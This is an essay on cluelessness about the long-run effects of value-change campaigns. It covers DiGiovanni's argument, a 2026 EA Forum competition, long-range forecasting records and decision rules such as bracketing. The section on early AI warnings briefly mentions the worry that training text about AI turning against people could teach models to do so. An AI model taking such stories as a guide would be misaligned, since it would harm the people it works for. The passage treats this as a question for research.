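DiGiovanni's rule has this result. The left envelope is worth one pound more than the right one on every probability function, so it is better before you look, but the two are incomparable afterwards. Someone who ranks all options never faces this conflict, because once they looked they would know whether X or Y was better. DiGiovanni cites Hare's paper and a 2025 paper by Tarsney and colleagues as sources for this objection.

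He replies that the principles give no information about the actual consequences of either option. Even if they show that we ought to rank X and Y, they don't show which to rank higher, so they can't justify preferring either. This is a good reply when the question is which campaign to choose, but it is a weaker defence of the conceptual premise, because conflict with an attractive principle counts against a view even if the principle doesn't settle what should replace it. The objection therefore gives some reason to doubt that options can be incomparable, but it doesn't help a campaigner decide whether to go ahead.

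### The 2026 competition

Toby Tremlett of the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and Will Aldred of the funder Macroscopic Ventures ran the competition. They asked entrants to attack one premise or the inference, or to accept the argument and say what an altruist should do next. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton. Clifton works for Macroscopic Ventures and had collaborated with DiGiovanni on related work, while Mogensen had no part in DiGiovanni's posts. When a commenter questioned the judges' independence, Aldred agreed that the arrangement wasn't ideal and said he had tried to recruit other experts.

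On 29 August, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* that 76 essays had been submitted. The judges did not award the prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a real solution, and said the entries had not significantly changed their minds. Because one judge wrote the argument and the other two had already worked on cluelessness, their verdict is only modest evidence that the argument withstood the essays' criticisms. Their comments on particular essays are more useful.

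Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500 with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. The campaign and counter-campaign from the earlier discussion of maximality illustrate his idea. Their long-run effects are exact opposites, and neither beats doing nothing on every probability function. But tossing a coin to decide which to run does, because whatever *p* is, the long-run effects average out and leave the 1 unit of good that either campaign does now. DiGiovanni's own criterion justifies an impartial preference for the coin toss, so his conclusion is false even if all three premises are true.

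Thornley generalises this. Under standard assumptions, if an action isn't best on any probability function, some random mixture of other actions beats it on all of them. He recommends avoiding such actions and choosing one that is the sole best option on at least one function. Clifton admired the argument but doubted that being best on one function is much reason to choose an action, since the same action may be terrible on another. He also disliked that the preference for the mixture disappears once the coin lands. The same thing happens in the envelope case.

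Thornley has since given up part of his case, a test for identifying actions that are never best. He had asked whether reflection could show that giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation was better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01. A commenter pointed out that a donation can fail to be better than slightly smaller or larger ones without being worse than them, and Thornley agreed that the test doesn't work. He still thinks the donation is never best, but he now has only a much harder test for showing it.

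His rule doesn't help someone who wants to change values for the better. Like the stricter rule that Mogensen considered, it forbids doing nothing in this example but permits either campaign, so the campaigner can't use it to choose between promoting concern for animals and promoting the opposite.

Magnus Vinding shared second place for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which he published under a pseudonym because he knew the judges. Like Lewis, he objects that maximality lets a single dissenting probability function block a verdict, but he proposes comparing options by degree instead. One simple formula he offers as an example divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' intervals by the sum of their half-widths. With *p* between 0.45 and 0.55, the campaign has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 100, so it beats doing nothing to a degree of only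 0.01. If *p* ranges from 0.49 to 0.8, the campaign's value runs from −19 to 601 and the degree is 291/310, or 0.94. Few people would treat these two cases alike, as maximality does.

Clifton replied that the edges of the set are too fuzzy for such a calculation. He also objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the formula's ranking. Vinding showed that this can happen but argued that it may be acceptable, since the background can change the two ranges differently. DiGiovanni saw no reason to think the top of the interval is further from zero than the bottom, which would leave the degree of preference unclear too. Grading doesn't help with campaigns where he is right, but it does when the evidence points mostly one way, which may be common for campaigners.

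The other joint winner, writing as Impartial Partially, accepted cluelessness about totals and defended a form of bracketing based on individual people. Seven further essays made the shortlist, including those by Dickens and Buhler. The judges found Marc Moffett's essay on the justification of altruistic preferences particularly well argued but less significant. In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, Ben West compares learning a new argument to receiving the result of a calculation one hadn't done, since one often already knew all the relevant facts. The comparison fits the discovery that wild-animal suffering bears on animal advocacy very well, but it doesn't show which way the remaining calculations would move the estimate.

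*A case for ignoring unawareness*, by Toby Crisford, considers the natural response that if the argument is right, no choice is better than any other, so we may as well assume it is wrong. Crisford acknowledges DiGiovanni's answer that we have reasons to act other than impartial ones. If the argument removes only the impartial reasons, it favours acting on the others rather than carrying on as before.

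### The premise that matters most for value interventions

Giving up the normative premise does little to help advocates of value interventions. If we may set aside consequences we are clueless about, DiGiovanni thinks we should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits, and the far future is no longer a reason to campaign. People who campaign for the sake of the far future need something like the normative premise themselves.

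Rejecting the conceptual premise helps campaigners more, since it lets them make a best guess about the total again. But that guess has to take account of every consideration they can find, including unusual ones such as insects on abandoned farmland or threats against digital minds, and it could easily come out against the campaign.

The case against value interventions therefore depends most on the empirical premise, but it needs only a weak version of that premise. DiGiovanni claims that we understand too little to compare any two actions, so a single convincing counterexample would refute him. A critic of value interventions can accept the counterexample and claim only that we understand too little to compare a particular campaign with doing nothing. Much of the evidence for this weaker claim is historical. DiGiovanni cites altruists' record of discovering considerations that reversed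 their earlier judgments, as well as how little we know about the mechanisms. A campaigner can answer this claim only by showing that even the most pessimistic reasonable estimate of *p* for that campaign is above the break-even point.

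## The record of long-range prediction

Whether we know enough to judge a campaign depends partly on how well people can predict social change. Anyone who expects a campaign to do good over centuries claims some skill at this. Researchers have scored predictions over periods of up to 25 years.

### Predictions that came due after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became known for finding that political experts were often no better than educated outsiders at predicting events up to five years ahead. He also asked some questions about events much further ahead, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, 47 people estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those asked in 1997 also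 judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The 47 people made about 6,500 forecasts in total.

The score is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The baseline in the table gives every case the same probability, which is the share of cases in which change occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, which makes the baseline harder to beat.

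| Average error | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did well, giving an average probability of 72 per cent to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9 per cent to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the other forecasters. Both groups' error on borders was about a third below the baseline for 5-year forecasts but only about an eighth below it for 25-year forecasts.

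The result for nuclear weapons depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Of the nine border changes, three involved Ethiopia, three were between former Soviet republics and two were in the former Yugoslavia, so there were far fewer independent events than forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues had deliberately chosen topics where change is slow and the warning signs are familiar. They attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". When they extrapolated the trend, the error of the border forecasts reached that of a 50 per cent guess at just over 50 years.

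A single run of history also makes it hard to tell skill from luck. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent, and the others put it at 18 per cent. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened. But even if the true risk had been 5 per cent a year, there would have been a 28 per cent chance of no attack in those 25 years.

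Economists have more data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West tested six statistical models on 136 series covering 10 economic variables in up to 18 countries. Some models were well calibrated up to 25 years ahead (outcomes fell within their predicted ranges about as often as they should), but none was at 50 years. For variables that do not return to a long-run average, a random walk did reasonably well. In its simplest form, its central forecast is always no change, so it can indicate how far a variable might move but not the direction, which a campaigner would need to know.

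Older predictions could extend the record, but many are too vague to score. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them in 2019 for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. One of the clearer predictions, made in 1980, was that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, when it was actually about 6.1 billion. Even a precise prediction can become impossible to check if the data needed are secret or governments stop collecting them.

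### Predictions about values

Predictions about borders, bombs and population do not directly test whether people can predict changes in values. The closest test of predictions about attitudes comes from the Forecasting Collaborative, a group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, which reported two tournaments on social change in the United States in 2023. Teams of social scientists saw past data on topics such as political polarisation and racial bias, then predicted the next 12 months. On average they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of ordinary people. But a year is a short time for attitudes to shift, so these results show little about whether anyone can foresee larger changes.

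Some changes in values should be easier to predict over 30 years than over one, because old people die and the young replace them. If 70 per cent of people under 30 hold a view and only 30 per cent of people over 70 do, support for it will probably grow, as long as people mostly keep the views they formed when young. But that trend would continue without a campaign, so the forecast doesn't measure what a campaign adds.

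No one can yet score predictions about values in the far future. In a talk summarised by Long Now (2015), Tetlock guessed that people in 2515 would view the way his audience judged political debate with roughly the contempt we have for the Salem witch trials. He also gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2025 American national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities as in 2005. That date has passed, but most of the estimates are classified. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* describes a related problem with a tournament in which 169 people estimated existential risks, and likens their long-range answers to opinion polls.

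### Predicting what an intervention changes

Someone can predict what will happen without knowing how an intervention would change it. The economist David Rhys Bernard makes this distinction in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund. An impact forecast estimates the difference between outcomes with and without the intervention. To score such forecasts quickly, he planned to use seven randomised trials that were already under way. Forecasters would see the early results, typically from about two years in, and predict the results after 5 to 10 years, which he would soon have.

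In the study that followed, 511 people made 25,980 forecasts. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than lay people, which is some evidence of skill at predicting causal effects over several years. But these forecasters had early measurements of the effects they were predicting, and no such measurements are available for a campaign's effects in the year 3000.

*Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had produced results. The average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger, but even over the short term, forecasters overestimated effects on average. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. If campaigners are like these forecasters, their confidence is no reason to raise *p*, the probability that the long-run effect is good.

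Bernard and the economist Eva Vivalt consider much longer periods in their chapter "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?" According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, they argue that nonlinear dynamics and incomplete data are among the obstacles to forecasting decades or centuries ahead. In a nonlinear system, a small initial error can grow, so accuracy at 10 years may be a poor guide to accuracy at 100.

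### Early warnings about AI

The other kind of record consists of judgments that people later reversed. The switch from beef to chicken is a fairly clear example from animal advocacy, since the number of animals affected can be counted. DiGiovanni also cites early advocacy about the risks of advanced AI, though the evidence there is much weaker.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. The institute first aimed to build advanced AI, but within a few years he was warning about the dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought similar warnings to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both men hoped more people would work on making AI safe before anyone knew how to build a dangerous system.

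Some people in the same movement now think the warnings may have sped up AI development. DiGiovanni, citing Oliver Habryka among others, writes that the warnings may have helped bring about the companies trying to build AGI and may have spread excitement about the technology. Two of DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor in the company, through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

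This is good evidence that the warnings influenced particular people, but much weaker evidence about when powerful AI would have arrived without them, which nobody can observe. Altman was also commenting on one of his company's best-known critics, so he had reason to enjoy the irony. DeepMind's founders were interested in AGI before they met Thiel and might have found other money. Google had begun its own large neural network project by 2011, and a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 drew companies into the field for commercial reasons.

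Even an accurate estimate of how much the warnings sped up AI would not be enough to determine whether they did more good than harm. Suppose the warnings led to research that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and each year by which they brought powerful AI forward added 1 point. They then did good on balance if they brought it forward by less than two years. Both figures are invented, and reasonable estimates could differ severalfold. Some also doubt that speed adds risk at all. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that faster technological progress might reduce the total risk.

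DiGiovanni mentions another way that warnings about AI could backfire. AI systems learn from internet text, which includes many stories about AI turning against people, and some researchers worry that such stories teach systems to behave that way. Developers can test this directly by training similar models with and without those texts and comparing them. The comparison would measure one side effect of the warnings, but not their total effect.

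A critic of DiGiovanni's argument disputes that this was a case of unawareness. Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing attention to a potent idea, and the critic remembers hearing in 2015 that Yudkowsky's institute was doing net harm for this reason. He guesses that most early advocates already thought their work might do net harm. DiGiovanni replies that they knew of the danger only in general terms and gave it too little weight because they had not worked out the specific ways it could happen.

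For someone planning a campaign, it makes little practical difference who is right. If the advocates thought of the danger but misjudged its size, their mistake was in weighing it, and listing more possible dangers would not have helped. Greaves's third condition for complex cluelessness concerns this kind of weighing.

### Why a list of reversals misleads

Examples of reversed judgments are easy to collect because reversals make good stories. People seldom write about a charity that seemed beneficial in 1990 and still does. As with historical shocks that left traces, the total number matters, since ten reversals among 20 judgments mean something different from ten among 1,000. If every reversal corrected a real mistake and every mistake eventually came to light, ten reversals in 20 would give a *p* of 0.5, and the campaign with a long-run effect of 1,000 units would be worth 1 unit. Ten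 in 1,000 would give a *p* of 0.99, and the campaign would be worth 981 units.

A list of reversed judgments can also omit mistakes that nobody has discovered, especially when their consequences lie far in the future. A reversal doesn't prove that the earlier judgment was mistaken, because the new one may be wrong. For example, many people thought that speeding up technology was good, then some decided it was bad because it hastened AI, and now others argue that moving faster might reduce the risk from AI.

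The entries are also not independent. Doubts about the early AI warnings and about technological progress both assume that faster AI development is dangerous, so counting them separately counts one consideration twice. If that assumption is wrong, both reversals would have to be undone.

Other examples are hypothetical. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that someone in the Middle Ages who cared about the long run might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and overlooked the value of science. This is plausible, but because it describes only what such a person might have done, historians could not use it to estimate how often people are wrong about whether their efforts will do good or harm. To get a fairer sample, researchers could list every project that some set of funders supported in a given year, record why the funders expected each one to do good, and have other people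 review all of the projects decades later.

### A test across fields

DiGiovanni proposes testing forecasting methods in fields where people can check their predictions. Overlooked considerations have overturned accepted views more often in some of these fields than in others. Researchers could count how often this has happened in each field, apply the same methods to questions with known answers, and see which methods remain accurate in the fields where it happens most. Those methods would be a better choice for questions about a civilisation with superintelligent AI, where we should expect to have overlooked many considerations.

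Suppose that experts correctly predict the direction of an effect 80 per cent of the time in a field with one such discovery in the last 50 years, but only 60 per cent of the time in a field with five. Suppose also that simple extrapolation is right 70 per cent of the time in the first field and 68 per cent in the second. Experts are better in the first field, but if both trends continued in a straight line, they would do no better than a coin toss in a field with seven discoveries, while extrapolation would still be right 67 per cent of the time.

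However, a field may have few past discoveries either because people understand it well or because nobody has looked, so the count is hard to interpret. The critic who questioned the AI example says that effective altruists talked a lot about undiscovered crucial considerations when he joined the movement, but that what they discuss now is mostly a more precise version of what they discussed in 2016. He grants that this could be because they are bad at looking. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how much effort people had put into searching each field, as well as how much they had found.

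Richard Ngo asked DiGiovanni whether a theory of politics as good as twentieth-century economics would let us judge how to found an AI safety movement. DiGiovanni said no, because a movement that succeeds in improving the far future is too unlike the cases such a theory would cover. On that view, good test results in familiar fields would not persuade him that we can judge total consequences, but they would still matter to someone who thinks that skill declines gradually as questions become less familiar.

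Tetlock and colleagues recommend settling such disagreements by having both sides state in advance what they expect and how much a result would change their minds. In their example, sceptics predict that expertise has no effect on accuracy beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and optimists predict an effect of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The specialists' actual advantage was 0.4 on nuclear weapons and about −0.08 on borders. If both predictions follow a normal distribution, the first result is about 800 times more likely on the optimists' view, and the second about six times more likely on the sceptics' view. Together the two results would strongly favour the optimists, but only because the researchers had picked questions that suited forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues therefore suggest that each side choose some of the questions used to test the other.

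For value interventions, the most useful questions would ask whether a campaign will raise or lower some measurable outcome relative to similar places without one. Suppose forecasters beat a simple baseline on such questions over 25 years, including questions chosen by sceptics, and did almost as well in fields with many past surprises. That would be real evidence of predictability, especially if values might lock in within a few decades, because campaigners would then need to foresee only the period before the lock-in. It would support their estimate of *r*, the probability that a campaign makes its values more likely to prevail. It would support an estimate of *q*, the probability that those values are better, much less, because no measurement at year 25 can show whether they are better. If accuracy fell to chance within 25 years, even if only in the fields with many surprises, the case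 for a range of *p* that includes the break-even point would be much stronger.

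## Whether a rule for deciding can give a verdict

If the reasonable values of *p* lie on both sides of the break-even point, comparing expected values does not settle whether to run a campaign. Maximality permits both running it and doing nothing, but the campaigner still has to do one or the other. Philosophers and altruists have proposed several rules that go further, and two imaginary campaigns illustrate how much each one settles.

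The cage campaign wants a law against keeping hens in cages. It would do 1 unit of good for hens within a few years, and it may also change how later generations see animals. The legacy campaign pays scholars to write a moral code for people who will live several centuries from now, and its organisers expect no benefit sooner. Each campaign's long-run effect is either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm. The probability that it is good is between 0.45 and 0.55, and can vary separately for each campaign. The expected value of the cage campaign is therefore between −99 and 101 units, and that of the legacy campaign is between −100 and 100. Maximality permits either campaign, as well as doing nothing.

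### Bracketing

Many people feel that the hens should decide the matter, because they are the only ones whose interests we can judge. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn this intuition into a formal rule. They start with a set of probability functions and a set of beneficiaries, which may be individuals or regions of space and time. An action *A* is at least as good as *B* for a group of beneficiaries if its expected total value for that group is at least as high on every function. It is better for the group if its value is also strictly higher on at least one function. The rule then has three steps:

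1. A group is a bracket-set for *A* and *B* if one of the two actions is at least as good as the other for that group.
2. A bracket-set is maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it.
3. *A* ranks above *B* if it is at least as good as *B* for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one.

The rule ranks two actions equally if they are equally good for every maximal bracket-set. If the comparison differs between maximal bracket-sets, or if no maximal bracket-set exists, the rule doesn't rank the actions.

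Kollin and colleagues illustrate the rule with Mogensen's choice between malaria nets and a sick child's wish. The nets do 10 units of good now for one child, and the wish does 1 unit for the other. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after the wish, but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after the nets. In total, the wish is worth 6 units and the nets are worth between −60 and 15, so the totals are incomparable. The two children form the only maximal bracket-set, and the nets are better for them.

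The same reasoning favours the cage campaign. If everyone alive in the next few decades counts as one beneficiary and everyone in the far future as another, the first group is a bracket-set, because the campaign does it 1 unit of good and adding the second group makes the comparison indeterminate. The cage campaign therefore ranks above both doing nothing and the legacy campaign.

The legacy campaign does as much for the present group as doing nothing, so the two rank equally. If the campaign requires even an evening's work from anyone now, doing nothing ranks higher, however much good the campaign might do in 2600.

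The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to this way of weighing. If we can't say which option is better for the far future, the reasons concerning the far future don't cancel exactly, so a small benefit to the hens need not decide the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a particular model of how reasons combine, which is the point in dispute. Their positive argument is that bracketing gives the intuitive answer in cases like the malaria nets, which is much less persuasive to people who don't share the intuition.

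### Dominated choices and cycles

A simpler version of the rule, called bottom-up bracketing, sets aside each beneficiary for whom the comparison is indeterminate and adds up the rest. It can recommend an action that is certain to be worse. Suppose *A* gives the hens 1 unit and one of two future groups 10, while *B* gives the hens nothing and the other future group 20. An event of completely unknown probability determines which group benefits from which action. Each future group might do better under either action, so bottom-up bracketing excludes both groups and recommends *A* because it is better for the hens. But *B* always produces 20 units in total, and *A* only 11.

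Kollin and colleagues prefer the three-step rule, which they call top-down bracketing, because it avoids this result. In this case, all the beneficiaries together form a bracket-set, and *B* is better for them. But Impartial Partially (2026) defends the simpler version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. Someone who thinks we must be able to justify an action to each person separately has some reason to accept the odd result, because we could not tell a member of either future group which action was better for them.

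Top-down bracketing also has an odd result. If we add a second flock of hens to the example, and *A* gives this flock 1 unit too, we can pair each flock with one of the future groups. *A* then ranks above *B* for each pair, but *B* ranks above *A* for everyone together. Kollin and colleagues think this is reasonable, because the two future groups together give a strong reason for *B* that neither gives alone.

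Cycles are a more serious problem for both versions. This example from Kollin and colleagues again involves an event of unknown probability. The first beneficiary could be the hens, and the second could be some later animals.

| Action | Hens now | Later animals if the event happens | Later animals if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| *B* | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| *C* | 0 | 10 | 20 |

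*A* ranks above *B* because the hens prefer it and the comparison for later animals is indeterminate. *B* ranks above *C* for the same reason. But in both cases *C* is better than *A* for the later animals by enough to outweigh the hens, so *C* ranks above *A*.

Anyone whose rankings go in a circle may accept a worse version of what they already have. Suppose someone ranks *A* above *B*, *B* above *C*, and *C* above *A*. They have *A* and are offered *A*⁻, a copy that is slightly worse for everyone but that they still rank above *B*. If they refuse, they are offered *B*, and if they refuse that, *C*. They know they would take *C* over *A* at the last offer, so they would take *B* at the second to avoid ending up with *C*. Their first choice is therefore between *A*⁻ and *B*, and they take *A*⁻.

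Kollin and colleagues avoid this by discarding, before bracketing begins, any plan that a person comparing total value on every probability function would have reason to abandon. That removes *A*⁻, because *C* is better in total whatever happens. The remaining plans lead to *B* or *C*, and bracketing picks *B*. But someone following this rule turns down *A*⁻ and ends up with *B*, which bracketing ranks lower. For a single choice among *A*, *B* and *C*, they suggest excluding an option only if another one outranks it and also outranks everything it outranks. That permits all three, so the campaigner gets no guidance.

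### Who counts as a beneficiary

The verdict for the cage campaign also depends on how we divide up the beneficiaries. Almost any action changes who will be born, so some happy people will exist only if the campaign goes ahead, and others only if it does not. If we treat each individual as a separate beneficiary and count never existing as zero, each of these groups can form part of a maximal bracket-set, and the two sets give conflicting verdicts. Bracketing would then rarely rank any two actions.

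Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead. A part of Europe in 2600 might contain happy people whatever we do, so we are clueless about it and can set it aside. This makes the rule more useful but harder to justify, because a region has no interests apart from those of the people and animals in it. A third option is to match individuals across possible histories by role, so that the first child born in a village counts as the same beneficiary whoever that child is. This would require a principled way of matching them.

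Even with regions, near-term effects may conflict. DiGiovanni (2025), in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, imagines a reform that removes between 5 and 30 per cent of each chicken's suffering but raises prices, so that people eat more fish and shrimp. For each year of a chicken's life that the reform improves, it might add between 0.5 and 25 per cent of a year of suffering on fish and shrimp farms. The net effect ranges from a 29.5 per cent reduction in suffering to a 20 per cent increase. The chickens then belong to one maximal bracket-set and the fish to another, so bracketing gives no verdict. If a ban on cages had a similar effect on what people eat, the cage campaign would lose its advantage over doing nothing, although better data on prices and diets might restore it.

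DiGiovanni would judge a campaign better than doing nothing only if its benefits outweigh its known backfire effects on every reasonable estimate, after allowing for effects nobody has thought of. He doubts that broad efforts to expand the moral circle meet this standard, because their benefits depend on many people changing their behaviour in ways nobody can control. When harms come sooner than benefits, they are easier to foresee, so bracketing may keep the harms and discard the benefits. He tentatively favours more humane slaughter of farmed insects and shrimp. If this raised their price, people would mostly switch to larger animals, and fewer animals would die because farms kill so many insects and shrimp per calorie.

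### If a lock-in is close enough to foresee

Bracketing favours near-term causes only because we are usually more clueless about the distant future. A value lock-in within decades could change that. Suppose a lock-in will certainly happen in 30 years, and someone can predict how the cage campaign will affect values until then. The table shows how bracketing ranks the campaign under different ranges of *p*.

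| Range of *p* for the cage campaign | Total value | Ranking against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | −99 to 101 | Above, because of the hens alone |
| 0.52 to 0.60 | 41 to 201 | Above, mostly because of the future |
| 0.40 to 0.48 | −199 to −39 | Below, despite the benefit to hens |

Once the whole range of *p* is on one side of the break-even point, everyone belongs to a single bracket-set, and the 1 unit for the hens hardly matters. The last row might describe a law that makes concern for animals a partisan issue shortly before the other party writes the rules that AI systems will enforce.

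The lock-in doesn't help the legacy campaign as planned, because the campaign's code would arrive centuries too late. The organisers could instead aim the campaign at the people who will design those AI systems. If its long-run effect were then 10,000 units, with *p* between 0.52 and 0.60, it would be worth between 400 and 2,000 units and would rank above the cage campaign.

Kollin and colleagues doubt that the prospect of lock-in lets us foresee the effects of our actions. We may know that human extinction would be bad without knowing which actions make it less likely. They cite Friederich's examples of nuclear disarmament, which might weaken deterrence and invite a first strike, and research on dangerous pathogens, which might help someone build a weapon. Even if we could foresee the next 30 years, we would also learn little about *q*, the probability that the campaign's values are better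 than rival values. If *r*, the probability that the campaign makes its values more likely to prevail, ranges from 0.55 to 0.65 and *q* from 0.6 to 0.9, the long-run effect is worth between 20 and 240 units. If *q* might be as low as 0.45, the effect could be as low as −30, and under bracketing we would again set the future aside.

### Simple heuristics

In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) distinguish asking which act is best from asking which decision procedure it is rational to follow, given limited time and information. A heuristic is a simple procedure that ignores some of the available information. They argue that ignoring long-run effects is often a rational heuristic for ordinary decisions, even if those effects matter most.

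Suppose the cage campaign's long-run effect is equally likely to be good or bad, and the campaigner can try to guess which. If the guesses are no better than chance, a campaigner who runs the campaign only when the guess is favourable will run it half the time and gain 0.5 units on average. Ignoring the guess and always running the campaign gains 1 unit on average, twice as much.

The advantage of ignoring the long run disappears if the guess is even slightly informative. At 51 per cent accuracy, following the guess is worth 10.5 units. The two procedures do equally well at 50.05 per cent, so ignoring the long run is better only if we know that our guesses are almost exactly as good as tossing a coin, and under complex cluelessness we don't know that.

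The rule "Do the most good you can foresee" favours the cage campaign and gives no reason to run the legacy campaign. "Support causes like those that brought about moral progress" might favour both. Experience can show which heuristics work for problems like choosing a charity to reduce hunger, but no one has observed which work well over centuries. Thorstad and Mogensen's case is strongest for everyday choices, which do not include running a campaign only for the sake of the far future.

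### Betting on predictable scenarios

Another approach is to act as if we live in a world where our effects are predictable. If nothing we do has a determinate value in the other worlds, perhaps only the predictable worlds should guide us. Kollin and colleagues mention a related extension of their theory that would set aside possible states of the world instead of beneficiaries.

This is the most favourable rule for the legacy campaign. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a stable institution adopts the code and applies it as its writers intended, which would do 800 units of good. Suppose also that there is a 50 per cent chance that the effects of both campaigns fade, leaving the legacy campaign worth nothing and the cage campaign worth 1 unit. If everything else is unpredictable, the legacy campaign scores 8 and the cage campaign about 0.5.

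Without the bet, the legacy campaign has no such advantage. If its value in the unpredictable 49 per cent of cases lies between −100 and 100, its expected value ranges from −41 to 57. To ignore those cases, we need a reason to treat an indeterminate quantity as zero, as bracketing does.

The bet also depends on which scenarios we describe, and a campaigner who describes only the favourable one can make almost any campaign look worthwhile. An institution might adopt the code and use it to justify cruelty, much as colonial governments used anti-slavery, and the harm would be just as predictable. If that would do 800 units of harm and has a 1.1 per cent chance of happening, the campaign's score falls from 8 to −0.8. DiGiovanni argues that whether we judge an intervention good or bad should not depend on comparing two very small probabilities, because we probably cannot tell 0.001 from 0.0001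 by intuition.

### Combining projects or tossing a coin

Two projects that might each do good or harm can together be certain to do good if one does well wherever the other does badly. Michael St. Jules, who writes about cause prioritisation on the EA Forum, has shown that a portfolio of projects can be better than doing nothing on every worldview even if no single project in it is.

For example, suppose a campaign to reduce meat-eating does 10 units of good for farmed animals and lets farmland return to nature, which increases the number of wild insects. The extra insects add 20 units of good if their lives are good and subtract 20 if their lives are bad. A second project builds solar panels on the abandoned land. This does 2 units of good for people but reduces the number of insects, which loses 15 units if their lives are good and gains 15 if they are bad.

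| Project | Insects' lives are good | Insects' lives are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Meat campaign | 30 | −10 |
| Solar panels | −13 | 17 |
| Both | 17 | 7 |

The pair is better than doing nothing, however likely it is that insects' lives are good. But someone who has already paid for one project has no determinate reason to add the other, so the method works best for a funder who can commit to both at once. Other donors may also undo the balance. DiGiovanni points out that filling one charity's funding gap can lead another donor to give to a different charity, whose work may have the effects the portfolio was meant to offset.

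The cage campaign could use this method against the harms it can identify, for instance by also funding better conditions on fish farms. Its long-run effects are harder to offset, because that requires a project that does good in the same circumstances where the campaign backfires. The offset would also have to be precise. Offsetting 99 per cent of the long-run effect would still leave a range of −1 to +1, and the low end would exactly cancel the 1 unit of good for the hens.

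Combining the legacy campaign with other projects cannot show that the campaign is worthwhile. The campaign is worth nothing at *p* = 0.5, so any portfolio that is better than doing nothing at that point gets its value from the other projects. Adding the campaign to a portfolio raises the total value on some functions and lowers it on others.

A coin toss can replace the second project. Suppose a counter-campaign does hens the same good as the cage campaign but has the reverse long-run effect. Tossing a coin between the two is worth 1 unit on every probability function. Thornley's competition entry relies on mixtures like this one, and his rule is to choose an option that is the sole best on at least one function. The cage campaign qualifies where its *p* is 0.55 and the legacy campaign's is 0.45, and the legacy campaign qualifies where these values are reversed. Doing nothing qualifies where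 both are 0.45, unless the opposite campaigns are also available. The rule therefore permits either campaign. It would also allow someone to fund the legacy campaign in January and its opposite in February, using a different probability function each time, and so pay for two campaigns that together have no expected effect.

Mixed options also conflict with the usual view that free information can't make a decision worse. Suppose a small project is sure to do 0.5 units of good. Before the coin lands, tossing it is better than the small project by 0.5 units. If it lands on the cage campaign, for example, the choice is then between 0.5 units and something worth −99 to 101, and the two are incomparable. Someone who expects to waver would therefore give up as much as 0.5 units of good for a machine that tossed the coin and carried out the result without telling them.

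Thornley can reply that his rule never requires a coin toss. On any function, the value of a mixture is an average of the values of the options in it, so a mixture is never the sole best option. He uses mixtures only to show that some options are wrong. This makes it less clear why an option should be wrong because of a mixture that the chooser has not identified and might never find. The rule also gives less guidance as uncertainty grows, because with a wider set of functions, more options are best on at least one function.

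### Waiting

A campaigner who can't tell which option is best might save the money and decide later. A fund that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows to about 2.65 times its size in 20 years, and by then people may know more about which campaigns work.

Waiting also has long-run effects. The fund's investments may finance companies that speed up AI, its trustees may come to care about other things, and a movement may shrink if its supporters save instead of campaigning. Doing nothing has a value of 0 in the calculations only because the other options are measured against it, so the 0 is not evidence of whether its consequences are good. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Resource guide*, classes saving money, research, gaining influence over AI and spreading better values as capacity-building, and does not accept that they are robustly positive. A fund and a moral code both give later people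 a means of acting and rely on them to use it well.

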